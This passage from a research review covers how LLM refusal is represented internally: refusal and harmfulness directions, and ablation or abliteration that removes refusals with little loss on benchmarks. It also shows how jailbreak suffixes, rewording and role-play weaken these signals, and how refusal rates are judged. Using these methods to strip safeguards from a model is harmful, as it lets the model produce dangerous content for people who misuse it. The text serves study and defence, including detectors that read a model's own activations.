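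Subtracting a fixed amount differs from attenuation. If we subtract half of r in the toy case, the harmful average's component falls from 4.8 to 2.3 and the harmless average's falls from −0.2 to −2.7. Attenuating by half instead gives 2.4 and −0.1. The two operations affect harmful requests almost identically, but attenuation barely changes harmless ones because their component is already close to zero.

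Halving a component needn't halve the refusals either. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability of refusal depends on the component c as follows:

p(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2c − 4))

The probability of refusal is then 99.6% with a component of 4.8, 69% with 2.4, and 2% with zero. The first half of the reduction lowers it by about 31 percentage points and the second half by about 67. If the program always takes the more likely option, as in the original experiment, the model refuses this request at both 4.8 and 2.4, so halving the component appears to have no effect.

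As the direction is weakened, the refusal rate over many requests could decline gradually, even though each single request switches abruptly from refusal to compliance. Requests with a small component along the direction would fall below the threshold first, and those with a large component would fall below it last. A study of attenuation therefore has to report results at several strengths over many requests. A test at one strength could make the direction look irrelevant or decisive, depending on where the threshold lies.

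### The effect on other abilities

Arditi and colleagues tested the original and ablated models on several standard benchmarks with checkable answers. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the scores for the largest model in each family before and after ablation.

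| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

After ablation, MMLU scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points, and GSM8K scores went up about as often as down. Most of these differences are indistinguishable from noise. The smaller models did nearly as well, except for Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K (from 48.1 to 41.8).

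The team also measured how well the models predict text, using the same −log p loss as in fine-tuning, averaged over tokens. On a sample of web text, ablation changed this loss by between −0.017 and +0.027. On responses the original models had written to harmless instructions, it increased the loss in all 13 models, by 0.003 to 0.068. For Llama-3 8B, the loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213, so the typical probability of the next token fell from about 82% to 81%.

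Subtracting r suppressed refusal about as well as ablation did, but it disturbed harmless text much more. The loss on the models' own responses rose by 0.10 to 0.60, and for Llama-3 8B the typical probability fell to 64%. This happens because subtraction shifts harmless activations as well as harmful ones. In the toy case, it turns the harmful average into the harmless one, as intended, but it also moves the harmless average from (1, −1) to (−2, −5), where its component along r is −5.2. Ablation moves the harmless average by only 0.2.

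TruthfulQA is the only test on which ablation lowered every model's score. The losses ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest models and reached 5.9 in Yi 6B. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics the models had learned to refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise and answered that no conclusive evidence supports it. The ablated version acknowledged that there was no definitive proof, but then suggested why governments might hide the truth. Ablation may therefore weaken a model's tendency to contradict false premises as well as to refuse, and tests based on exam questions or school mathematics would not detect that loss.

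## What do these dimensions stand for, and is there one or many?

A model can refuse a request because it detects danger, or because the wording resembles other requests it has learned to refuse. The usual method of finding a refusal direction, comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, can't distinguish these cases. The direction it finds could therefore represent harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture. If it is a mixture, there may be more than one direction.

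### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate recognition of harm from refusal by reading activations at two points in the prompt. They studied Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, whose chat templates put a few marker tokens between the user's request and the response. The two points were the last token of the request and the last marker, both of which can draw on the whole request. When the team left out the markers, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. This drop suggests that refusal forms partly while the model processes the markers, although the unfamiliar format may explain some of it.

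To find out what each position represents, the team looked at requests where harm and refusal come apart. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model had refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it had answered. They then scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

score = cos(x, harmful average) − cos(x, harmless average)

Here x is the request's activation and cos is cosine similarity, so a positive score places the request with the harmful group. At the end of the request, the scores mostly matched whether the request was harmful, even when the model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last marker, the scores instead matched whether the model had refused.

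Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama-2, the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

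Both directions can produce refusals, so the team needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. In this test, recognising harm should lead the model to agree rather than refuse.

| Request | Change to the activations | Typical answer to "could this cause harm?" |
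|---|---|---|
| Harmless | none | No |
| Harmless | add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | add refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | none | Certainly |
| Harmful | subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | subtract refusal direction | Certainly |

Changing the harmfulness direction reversed the model's judgement of the request, which changing the refusal direction generally didn't do. However, subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests also tended to produce "Certainly". In this test, the refusal direction therefore behaves much like a direction for saying no, whatever the question. This fits Arditi and colleagues' observation that Llama-3 8B could still pick out harmful requests from a list after ablation.

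The harmfulness direction could still reflect vocabulary or phrasing, as Wang and colleagues' classifiers seemed to. A pure vocabulary effect is less likely, because Zhao and colleagues took their harmless but refused requests from XSTest, which uses alarming words, and these still scored as harmless at the end of the request. Phrasing is harder to exclude, because many XSTest requests are ordinary questions and may resemble the harmless group for that reason. The question test is better evidence, since there is no obvious reason why a direction that tracked only phrasing would change the model's answer about harm.

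### Where recognition fails to produce refusal

Later studies support the separation but differ on how complete it is. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same basic structure in five model families. In Llama-3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. Some alignment is unsurprising, because the team calculated both directions from the same harmful and harmless requests, changing only the position.

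*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports less overlap between harmfulness and refusal in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. The change in activations that accompanies refusal had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harmfulness direction at every layer. It also kept growing into the late layers, whereas harmful and harmless requests were most distinct in the middle ones. When the harmfulness direction was added in a middle layer, its effect faded before the output. In Llama-3, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues produced refusals by adding a harmfulness direction to every token of the request. The link between recognising harm and refusing therefore seems to vary between models.

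*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports the same gap for translated requests, based on tests of three models in 18 languages. In languages with relatively little training data, the models often complied with harmful requests even though linear classifiers could still detect harm in their activations. For all but the languages with the least data, the classifiers scored a harmful request as more harmful than a harmless one at least 85% of the time. The harm-related signal often had too small a component along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. Each harmless request replaced the harmful phrase in its counterpart, so the classifiers may have detected particular phrases, but even that information would have been enough to tell the two apart.

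Jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, can weaken either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, persuasive rewording sometimes made a harmful request score as harmless. Nonsense suffixes and elaborate framing mainly weakened the refusal signal, and some of these prompts still scored as harmful. Chua and colleagues found a similar split. Asking the model to play a character weakened the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, while disguising the request as code weakened both. Rewording weakened the harmfulness signal, and the model complied even though the refusal direction stayed active. This last result is hard to reconcile with the view that a strong component along the refusal direction is enough to cause refusal.

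Chua and colleagues also found a clear harmfulness signal in the models' activations while they were writing harmful responses, even for some prompts that had not registered as harmful. They interpret this as the model recognising what it is writing. But they derived the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful responses with harmless ones, so it may just reflect the content of the text so far. They use this direction in a training method that couples harmfulness with refusal, which cut the average attack success rate by a factor of more than 4.5 in two models. The attacks used only prompts, so the result doesn't show what would happen under ablation.

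### A detector that reads the model's own activations

If a model represents harm even when it fails to refuse, that representation can be used to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard from their end-of-request score. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the averages, and it labels a request as harmful if the score, averaged over layers, is positive. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate eight-billion-parameter model trained to classify unsafe text. Each cell gives Latent Guard's accuracy first, then Llama Guard 3's.

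| Requests on which the chat model had failed | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a nonsense suffix | 100% / 100% | 91% / 99% | 100% / 98% |
| Harmful, reworded persuasively | 42% / 0% | 65% / 7% | 75% / 18% |
| Harmful, with elaborate framing | 100% / 76% | 100% / 50% | 54% / 91% |
| Harmful, stated plainly but answered | 94% / 46% | 59% / 37% | 55% / 59% |
| Harmless but refused | 100% / 84% | 79% / 50% | 92% / 50% |

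Latent Guard was more accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons and less accurate in three. Its biggest advantage was on persuasive rewording, although it still missed over half of those requests in Llama-2. It trailed by the most on elaborate framing in Qwen2, where it did little better than chance. The last row matters because a detector that labeled everything harmful would score 100% on the first four rows and 0% on the last.

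The team also fine-tuned models to comply, using 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began answering new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores barely changed. Undoing refusal therefore left the recognition of harm largely intact. Anyone who controls an open-weight model can switch the detector off, so it protects a model only while someone trustworthy is running that model.

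### Changing what a model reads and what it does

Because harmfulness and refusal are separate, the interpretation of a suppression experiment depends on which signal it weakens. If the numbers that represent a dangerous word at the input contain less of what marks it as dangerous, every later layer processes a milder version of the request. The model may then answer because it didn't detect the danger. Removing a refusal direction in a later layer leaves the earlier representation of harm intact and changes how the model responds to it.

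These two changes should have different effects even if they reduce refusals equally. A model with a weakened input should judge the request less harmful when asked, and it may answer a milder question than the one the user posed. A model that has lost only its refusal direction should still judge the request harmful and answer it as written. Researchers can't tell the changes apart by counting refusals, so they have to ask the model how harmful the request is or check whether its response addresses what the user asked.

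Zhao and colleagues' question test shows this contrast, but they intervened on activations, not input embeddings. Extending their conclusion to embeddings is an inference, but a plausible one, because Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that later layers, and not the embedding itself, push the model towards refusal. Changing the embedding would therefore presumably affect refusal by changing how later layers process the word.

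### Cones of refusal directions

Refusal itself, apart from harmfulness, may involve more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that meet two conditions, rather than computing one by subtracting averages. Adding more of the direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones.

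The directions they found had fewer side effects than differences of means. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference of means reduced the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the new direction reduced it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average with the new directions. This suggests that part of the drop in truthfulness that Arditi and colleagues observed comes from other things the difference of means picks up, rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

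They then looked for whole regions in which every direction meets the conditions. They describe each region as a cone, built from unit vectors b₁ to bₙ at right angles to one another:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane in which neither coordinate is negative. It includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The cone excludes negative weights because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal.

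To test a cone, the team drew 256 random directions from it and ablated each in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. However, the weakest directions got worse as the team added dimensions, most quickly in small models. The team suggests that larger models have more room for separate directions, since Qwen 2.5 14B uses 5,120 numbers per activation and the 1.5B version uses 1,536. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

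A five-dimensional cone doesn't necessarily mean five mechanisms. If two directions are at right angles, ablating one leaves the other unchanged at that point, but later layers can connect them. Suppose that an activation is (3, 1) and that the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving (3, 4). If we ablate the first coordinate before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 1) and stays (0, 1), so the second coordinate ends up as 1 instead of 4. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect with a refusal direction at right angles to the difference of means. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

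They therefore defined a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. Several directions came close to this standard and still affected refusal more than random directions did, though each further direction tended to have a weaker effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together reduced refusal more than ablating one, which suggests that they don't all represent the same mechanism.

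This is good evidence that more than one route to refusal exists, but it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on each. The team partly addressed this by optimising nonsense suffixes to weaken one of the independent directions. About 36% of the resulting prompts produced harmful answers. The suffixes did weaken the direction, so a prompt can affect it, but this doesn't show that ordinary prompts engage it. The researchers also note that training all the directions towards the same target responses may have made them more alike, and that there may be other regions they didn't find.

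### Different directions for different refusals

Joad and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The types include hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, incomplete requests, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma, directions for safety and content policy tended to be more similar to one another than to directions for missing information or missing abilities.

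The researchers tested the directions on 200 requests, half of them harmful, chosen so that the unmodified models refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. At the highest strengths they report, adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma raised the refusal rate to between 92% and 100% for harmful requests and between 93% and 100% for harmless ones. No direction made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Smaller additions raised both rates together along much the same curve.

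When a model refuses nearly every request, any set of directions looks alike, so the results at lower strengths are more informative. One exception is the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both rates close to their starting point of 50%.

The directions differed more clearly in the style of refusal they produced. Adding the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals emphasizing that the model isn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produced brief statements that the model didn't understand, and safety directions produced refusals that mentioned harm or illegality.

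Ablation gave a different result from addition. The team ablated each of the 11 directions separately, then one calculated from a mixture of all 11 types, and each time measured the share of previously refused harmful requests that no longer drew a refusal.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the 11 | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Strongest of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
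| Mixture | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Ablating a safety direction changed only 2 to 14% of refusals on the mixed pool in the table, but elsewhere in the same paper, ablating that direction sharply reduced refusals in tests of safety requests. The different sets of requests may explain part of the gap. The mixture still did better than any single direction in all three models.

### How the answer can be both one and many

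A simple model can explain why many directions work for adding refusal while few work for removing it. Suppose each of the 11 directions is the sum of a shared part and an individual part of equal length, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, within the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues typically found. Each direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 (1/√2) with the shared part.

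Adding any of the 11 directions with strength α raises the shared component by 0.71α. If refusal depends on that component, all 11 have the same effect on whether the model refuses, while their individual parts can influence the wording.

Ablation depends on the square of the similarity. Take an activation with a component c along the shared part and nothing along the individual parts. Ablating a direction d changes the shared component to:

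new component = c × (1 − (similarity of d with the shared part)²)

For any single direction, this is c × (1 − 0.5), so half of the component remains. That can be enough for a model to keep refusing, as the example of attenuation showed. Averaging the 11 directions preserves the shared part but shrinks the individual parts, because they point different ways. The average has a similarity of about 0.96 with the shared part, so ablating it removes about 92% of the component.

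Real activations are less tidy, but Joad and colleagues found internal evidence of such a structure. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. A small core of features was active across many types of refusal, while many others appeared only for particular topics or styles. Adding a few refusal-related features to the activations produced the same trade-off as before, while adding random features had a much weaker effect. Another language model labelled the features, but its labels are only a rough guide to their meaning. Some core features received one label for harmful requests and another for requests beyond the original model's abilities.

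*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that accepts several kinds of input. The model's refusal directions for seven input settings shared one main component, which accounted for about 80% of their variance. A second component reflected the type of input.

The idea of a shared core also helps reconcile the findings of Joad and colleagues with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that refusal directions were similar across risk categories while harmfulness directions varied more. Zhao and colleagues compared different kinds of danger, whereas Joad and colleagues also included refusals unrelated to danger. A shared core would make refusal directions look more uniform in the first comparison than in the second.

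A single shared component doesn't explain the cones as easily. If five directions at right angles were arranged evenly around one shared direction, each would have a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with it. Ablating one would remove only 20% of the shared component. Connections between layers could increase that effect, but they can't explain the nearly independent directions, because the standard for independence rules out such connections. A reasonable interpretation is that one dominant component controls most refusals and weaker mechanisms can also contribute.

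*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), which compares older and newer open-weight models, reviews this dispute and mentions a study of Llama-3 8B with a compatible result. That study found one dominant direction for refusal and several smaller ones, including one for role-play, that modified its effect. Young also points out that finding several dimensions in a representation doesn't show that one must remove them all to stop refusals. The number of directions that represent refusal can therefore differ from the number needed to change it.

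### What safety training changes

The structure of refusal depends partly on the training that produced it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), an early study of offensive language, compared GPT-2 before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of the preference training described earlier. After DPO, the model produced less toxic text, but its parameters had hardly changed. It had learned to avoid using the parts of its feed-forward blocks that promote toxic words, but those parts were still there and could still produce toxic text.

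The study attributed much of this avoidance to a small group of "toxic neurons", units in the feed-forward blocks that push the output towards offensive words. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation in GPT-2 and three larger models. In the pre-DPO version of each model, they changed only the toxic neurons, setting them to their average values from after DPO. In GPT-2, DPO had lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.210, but changing these neurons lowered it only to 0.465, or 24% of the full effect. In the larger models the share was between about 2% and 17%. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, with about half moving away from toxicity and half towards it.

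The ability therefore seems to survive training, which suppresses it through many small changes. Both studies concern models that continue text without swearing or insulting anyone, which is a different task from refusing requests.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for individual parameters that help a model produce harmful responses but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. They removed 0.0005 to 0.001% of the parameters, which would be about 40,000 to 80,000 in an eight-billion-parameter model. Harmful answers dropped sharply, even under strong jailbreaks, while performance on most other tests changed little. Instruction-following suffered most, partly because the altered models became more cautious.

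Parameters found using one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. After researchers altered these parameters, the models could still detect harmful requests, refuse them and explain what was wrong with them. When the researchers also removed the models' ability to refuse, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. Producing a harmful answer thus relies on parameters largely separate from those for recognising harm and for refusing, so a model can lose its refusals and still be able to answer.

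Orgad and colleagues conclude that refusal works as a gate in front of abilities that safety training doesn't remove, though their other results complicate this conclusion. In released versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of training, harmful answers became more separable from ordinary abilities as safety training progressed. After supervised fine-tuning, removing refusal eliminated most of this separation, but after DPO, a form of preference training, some of it remained. Preference training had therefore changed how the model organises harmful answers, as well as adding a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of the ability, so the knowledge had largely survived, though in some cases the fine-tuned model copied the form of a harmful answer without useful content.

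Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation for why one direction dominates. In supervised fine-tuning, a training step on the first token of the target response pushes the last layer's activation in the direction

push = w − (average of all token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities)

where w is the vector that the model uses to score the target token. If most refusals begin with the same word, w is the same in most examples, so they all push in a similar direction. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that Labunets studied, the differences between harmful requests and the harmless average were indeed concentrated, with an effective number of dimensions between about one and three.

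The pretrained version had no direction whose ablation noticeably reduced refusals, but the version after supervised fine-tuning did. Ablation had a larger effect after later training stages, although the direction itself changed little. The main axis of the changes that training pushed for only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56, ignoring sign, in a middle layer. Repeated openings may therefore explain part of the concentration in this one small model, and Labunets finds that more varied openings reduce this concentration. The account also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the refusal direction behaves much like a direction for saying no.

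### When later layers compensate

Ablation can mislead about what a component normally does, because later layers may compensate for its absence. Young describes earlier ablation studies that found this effect, often called self-repair. If a component normally contributes 3 units to refusal and later layers add 2 extra units after its removal, refusal falls by only 1 unit, so an experiment that measured only the final output would underestimate the component's role.

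Even when researchers ablate a direction at every layer, later layers could still produce refusal along another one. Joad and colleagues mention a 2026 study that found such "hydra" features, which stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier refusal features. These backups would fail the test of representational independence, because they become more active when another signal is suppressed. Wollschläger and colleagues' method would therefore tend to exclude them, and could undercount the mechanisms that can produce refusal.

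Stronger compensation is one possible reason why some newer models keep more of their refusals after ablation, but Young didn't measure it. A model that still refuses after one direction is removed might represent refusal in more dimensions from the start, or its later layers might rebuild the signal. To tell these apart, researchers would have to record activations in the later layers before and after ablation and check whether a second signal was already present or appeared only afterwards.

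## How are lost refusal and preserved coherence measured?

Most of the results so far depend on a person or a program labeling whether each response is a refusal and whether it makes sense, often for thousands of responses. The labeling methods count different things, and some become less reliable once a researcher has changed the model's internals.

### Five separate outcomes

When a model responds to a request that it used to refuse, its response can pass or fail five tests:

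- It contains no stock refusal phrase.
- It complies, which means that the model takes up the task instead of declining it.
- It is coherent, without gibberish or loops.
- It answers the question that the user asked.
- The answer is correct.

Suppose developers trained a model to refuse arithmetic and a researcher then suppressed its refusals. A user asks how many eggs are in 12 boxes of 6. The table shows five hypothetical responses.

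| Response | No refusal phrase | Complies | Coherent | Answers the question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Twelve boxes of six eggs make 62 eggs." | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "Sure! Eggs come in boxes, which protect the shells." | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| "A grocer would be a better person to ask." | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| "I'm sorry, I can't draw the boxes, but there are 72 eggs." | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
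| "Eggs eggs twelve eggs eggs eggs" | yes | no | no | no | no |

A program that searches for refusal phrases would count four of these responses as successes and reject the only correct one. The response about eggshells is the hardest to classify because the model starts on the task but never gets to the question. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as compliance.

Studies of refusal directions mostly measure the first three outcomes. The answers' correctness is harder to establish because the requests concern harmful subjects and few people have the expertise to check the answers.

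### Searching for refusal phrases

Phrase matching detects refusals by searching each response for expressions such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the response has at least ten characters, isn't an error message or a block from the provider, and contains none of 30 phrases. This method is free and always gives the same result for the same response, so the researchers could apply it to about 215,000 responses. They warn that it can miss refusals with unusual wording and can count a compliant answer as a refusal if it contains one of the phrases.

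*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, shows how common these errors are. Two people labelled 200 responses from 32 models, and the researchers compared phrase matching with their consensus. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | People: refusal | People: compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase found | 53 | 4 |
| No refusal phrase | 41 | 102 |

Responses containing a phrase from the list were nearly always real refusals (53 of 57, or 93%). But phrase matching missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. It would therefore give a compliance rate of 71.5%, whereas people judged it to be 53%.

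*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a similar gap for 100 responses that three experts labelled. Phrase matching gave the same label as the majority of the experts on 62% of the responses, while GPT-4 as a judge did so on 92%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can make a method look better than it is, because two labellers who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

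κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers agreed with one language-model judge on 91% of responses and with another on 79%. They assumed guessing would produce 50% agreement, which gives kappas of 0.82 and 0.58. They had chosen difficult responses, so agreement on typical ones was probably higher.

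Usually, researchers calculate chance agreement from how often each labeller uses each label. In the biosecurity study, people labelled 47% of responses as refusals and phrase matching labelled 28.5%. Two labellers who assigned labels at random with these frequencies would both choose "refusal" in 0.47 × 0.285 = 13.4% of cases and both choose "compliance" in 0.53 × 0.715 = 37.9%, so chance agreement is 51.3%. Observed agreement was 77.5%, which gives:

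κ = (0.775 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513) = 0.54

Agreement between the two human raters had a kappa of 0.81. A language model fine-tuned to recognise refusals agreed with their consensus at a kappa of 0.80, so it was about as reliable as a person on these responses.

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be misleadingly low when nearly all responses deserve the same label, as is usually true of coherence. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), people labelled 300 responses for compliance, refusal and coherence. They agreed about coherence on 85.2% of the responses, but its kappa was only 0.24, compared with 0.80 for compliance and 0.82 for refusal.

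The paper attributes the low kappa to the rarity of incoherent text, and a reconstruction shows why. If two raters each called 89% of responses coherent, they would agree 80.4% of the time by chance (0.89² + 0.11²), which leaves little room to do better. A kappa of 0.24 therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless. But the same figures imply that the raters would have agreed that a response was incoherent in only about 3.6% of cases and disagreed in 14.8%. Their high raw agreement comes almost entirely from responses both called coherent, and they seldom agreed on which responses had broken down.

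### Classifiers, language models and people

Most recent studies replace or supplement phrase matching with an automatic judge. The judge is either a classifier trained on labelled responses or a general-purpose chat model that follows written criteria. WildGuard, for example, is a classifier that labels refusal and harmful content separately.

The judge's scoring criteria determine which of the five outcomes it measures. The GPT-4 judge described above rated responses from 1 to 10, with 1 for refusals and irrelevant answers and 10 for harmful responses that fully answered the request. The grocer and eggshells examples would probably get the same low score on this scale, but a classifier that only detects refusals might distinguish them.

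Judges also vary in strictness. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* compared four judges with human consensus and found kappas from 0.74 to 0.94. The strictest judge rejected ten responses that people had labelled as compliant. Attack success rates from two papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers used different judges.

Some disagreement comes from the categories themselves. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of defences for models that accept images, a person and a language model judge labelled the same 100 responses. Their kappa was 0.794 when they only had to tell refusals from other responses, but 0.438 when they also had to tell direct refusals from indirect ones. The person labelled 29 responses "direct" that the judge labelled "indirect". These responses declined the request and then offered an alternative, which made them indirect under the written rules,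 so the judge had followed the rules more closely. Such responses are likely to become more common as developers train models to offer safe help instead of a plain refusal.

People don't always agree on simple refusals either, so no judge can match every person's labels. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models to find out whether copies that differ only in their random seeds are vulnerable to the same prompts. Two of the researchers independently labelled 1,200 responses and reached a kappa of 0.65. The three people who labelled test data for WildGuard reached 0.72 on a version of kappa for several raters.

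Judges may also be least reliable on the models most vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared a classifier's labels with human labels for 12 models and found that agreement, measured by kappa, fell as a model's attack success rate rose (a correlation of −0.96). Kappa was lowest, at 0.71, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which gave incoherent replies 31.1% of the time. The classifier's confidence did not reliably predict these errors. The most vulnerable models were also the smallest, and each kappa is based on about 80 replies, so the results don't establish that vulnerability itself causes the disagreement. They do suggest that incoherent text makes refusal harder to label.

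### How editing a model affects the labels

These checks give only limited evidence about models whose internals researchers have changed. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* did include responses from models steered through their activations, and in one control condition the judge labeled far more attacks successful than people did. Young's comparison of released models whose parameters were edited to remove refusal offers much more data. It applies both phrase matching and WildGuard to the same responses to 972 harmful requests, from ten original models and 42 edited versions.

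In the main study, agreement between the two methods on full responses fell from a kappa of 0.73 for the original models to 0.40 for the edited ones. Rare labels can't explain the drop, because raw disagreement also rose, from about 8% of responses to 28% by Young's counts.

Phrase matching and WildGuard disagree in both directions. In the main study, 5,897 responses from edited models contained a refusal phrase but WildGuard didn't label them as refusals, and it labeled another 2,859 as refusals that contained no such phrase. Earlier tests had mostly found that phrase matching missed refusals, and Young expected the same, but over full responses phrase matching counted 8.4 percentage points more refusals than WildGuard. The excess came from long answers, where edited models often add a warning or disclaimer late in the response. Phrase matching counts such an answer as a refusal even when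 WildGuard counts it as compliance.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how much of each response is searched. When Young searched only the first 100 tokens, the two methods' average refusal rates differed by 0.5 percentage points, because large errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. For individual models, the two rates differed by an average of 7.0 points in either direction, and the difference was statistically significant for 25 of the 42 edited models. If phrase matching overstates refusal by 7 points in one model and understates it by 7 in another, two models that refuse equally often will appear to differ by 14 points.

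It's unclear whether WildGuard or phrase matching is more accurate. WildGuard agreed well with a second language-model judge on the edited models (a kappa of 0.82), but two judges can share the same errors. Young had no human labels and notes that nobody has validated WildGuard on edited models. In an earlier benchmark of unedited models, which Young cites, the kappa with human labels was 0.61 for WildGuard and 0.37 for phrase matching. That favours WildGuard, but it may still misclassify the mixtures of answer and disclaimer that edited models produce.

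A response can be correctly labelled as a non-refusal without being harmful. Of the responses from the main study's edited models that WildGuard didn't label as refusals, a separate classifier labelled 75.1% as harmful. Tests for harmful content can also mislead, because a model that writes only gibberish can score as safe.

### Measuring fluency

The simplest test of coherence is a program that checks for empty responses, long repetitions and unprintable characters. Young's version flagged at most 0.6% of responses from any original or edited model in the main comparison. This is good evidence that the edits rarely produced obvious gibberish, but such a program would pass every response in the egg example except perhaps the one that repeats "eggs".

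Perplexity gives a more graded measure of fluency. It is based on the same −log p that developers minimise during fine-tuning:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability that a model assigns to each token in a text. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their values of −log p are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The average is 1.39, which gives a perplexity of 4. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

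Researchers can use perplexity to check whether the edited model's text looks normal, by having the original model score it, or to check how well the edited model still predicts language, by having it score existing text. Arditi and colleagues did the latter, using the average of −log p, from which perplexity is calculated. Neither method tests whether a statement is true. "Twelve boxes of six eggs make 62 eggs" is false, but it is ordinary English and most of its tokens are easy to predict.

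Text that gets stuck repeating a word can have lower perplexity, because after several repetitions of "eggs", another "eggs" becomes the most probable next token. Repetition therefore has to be checked separately.

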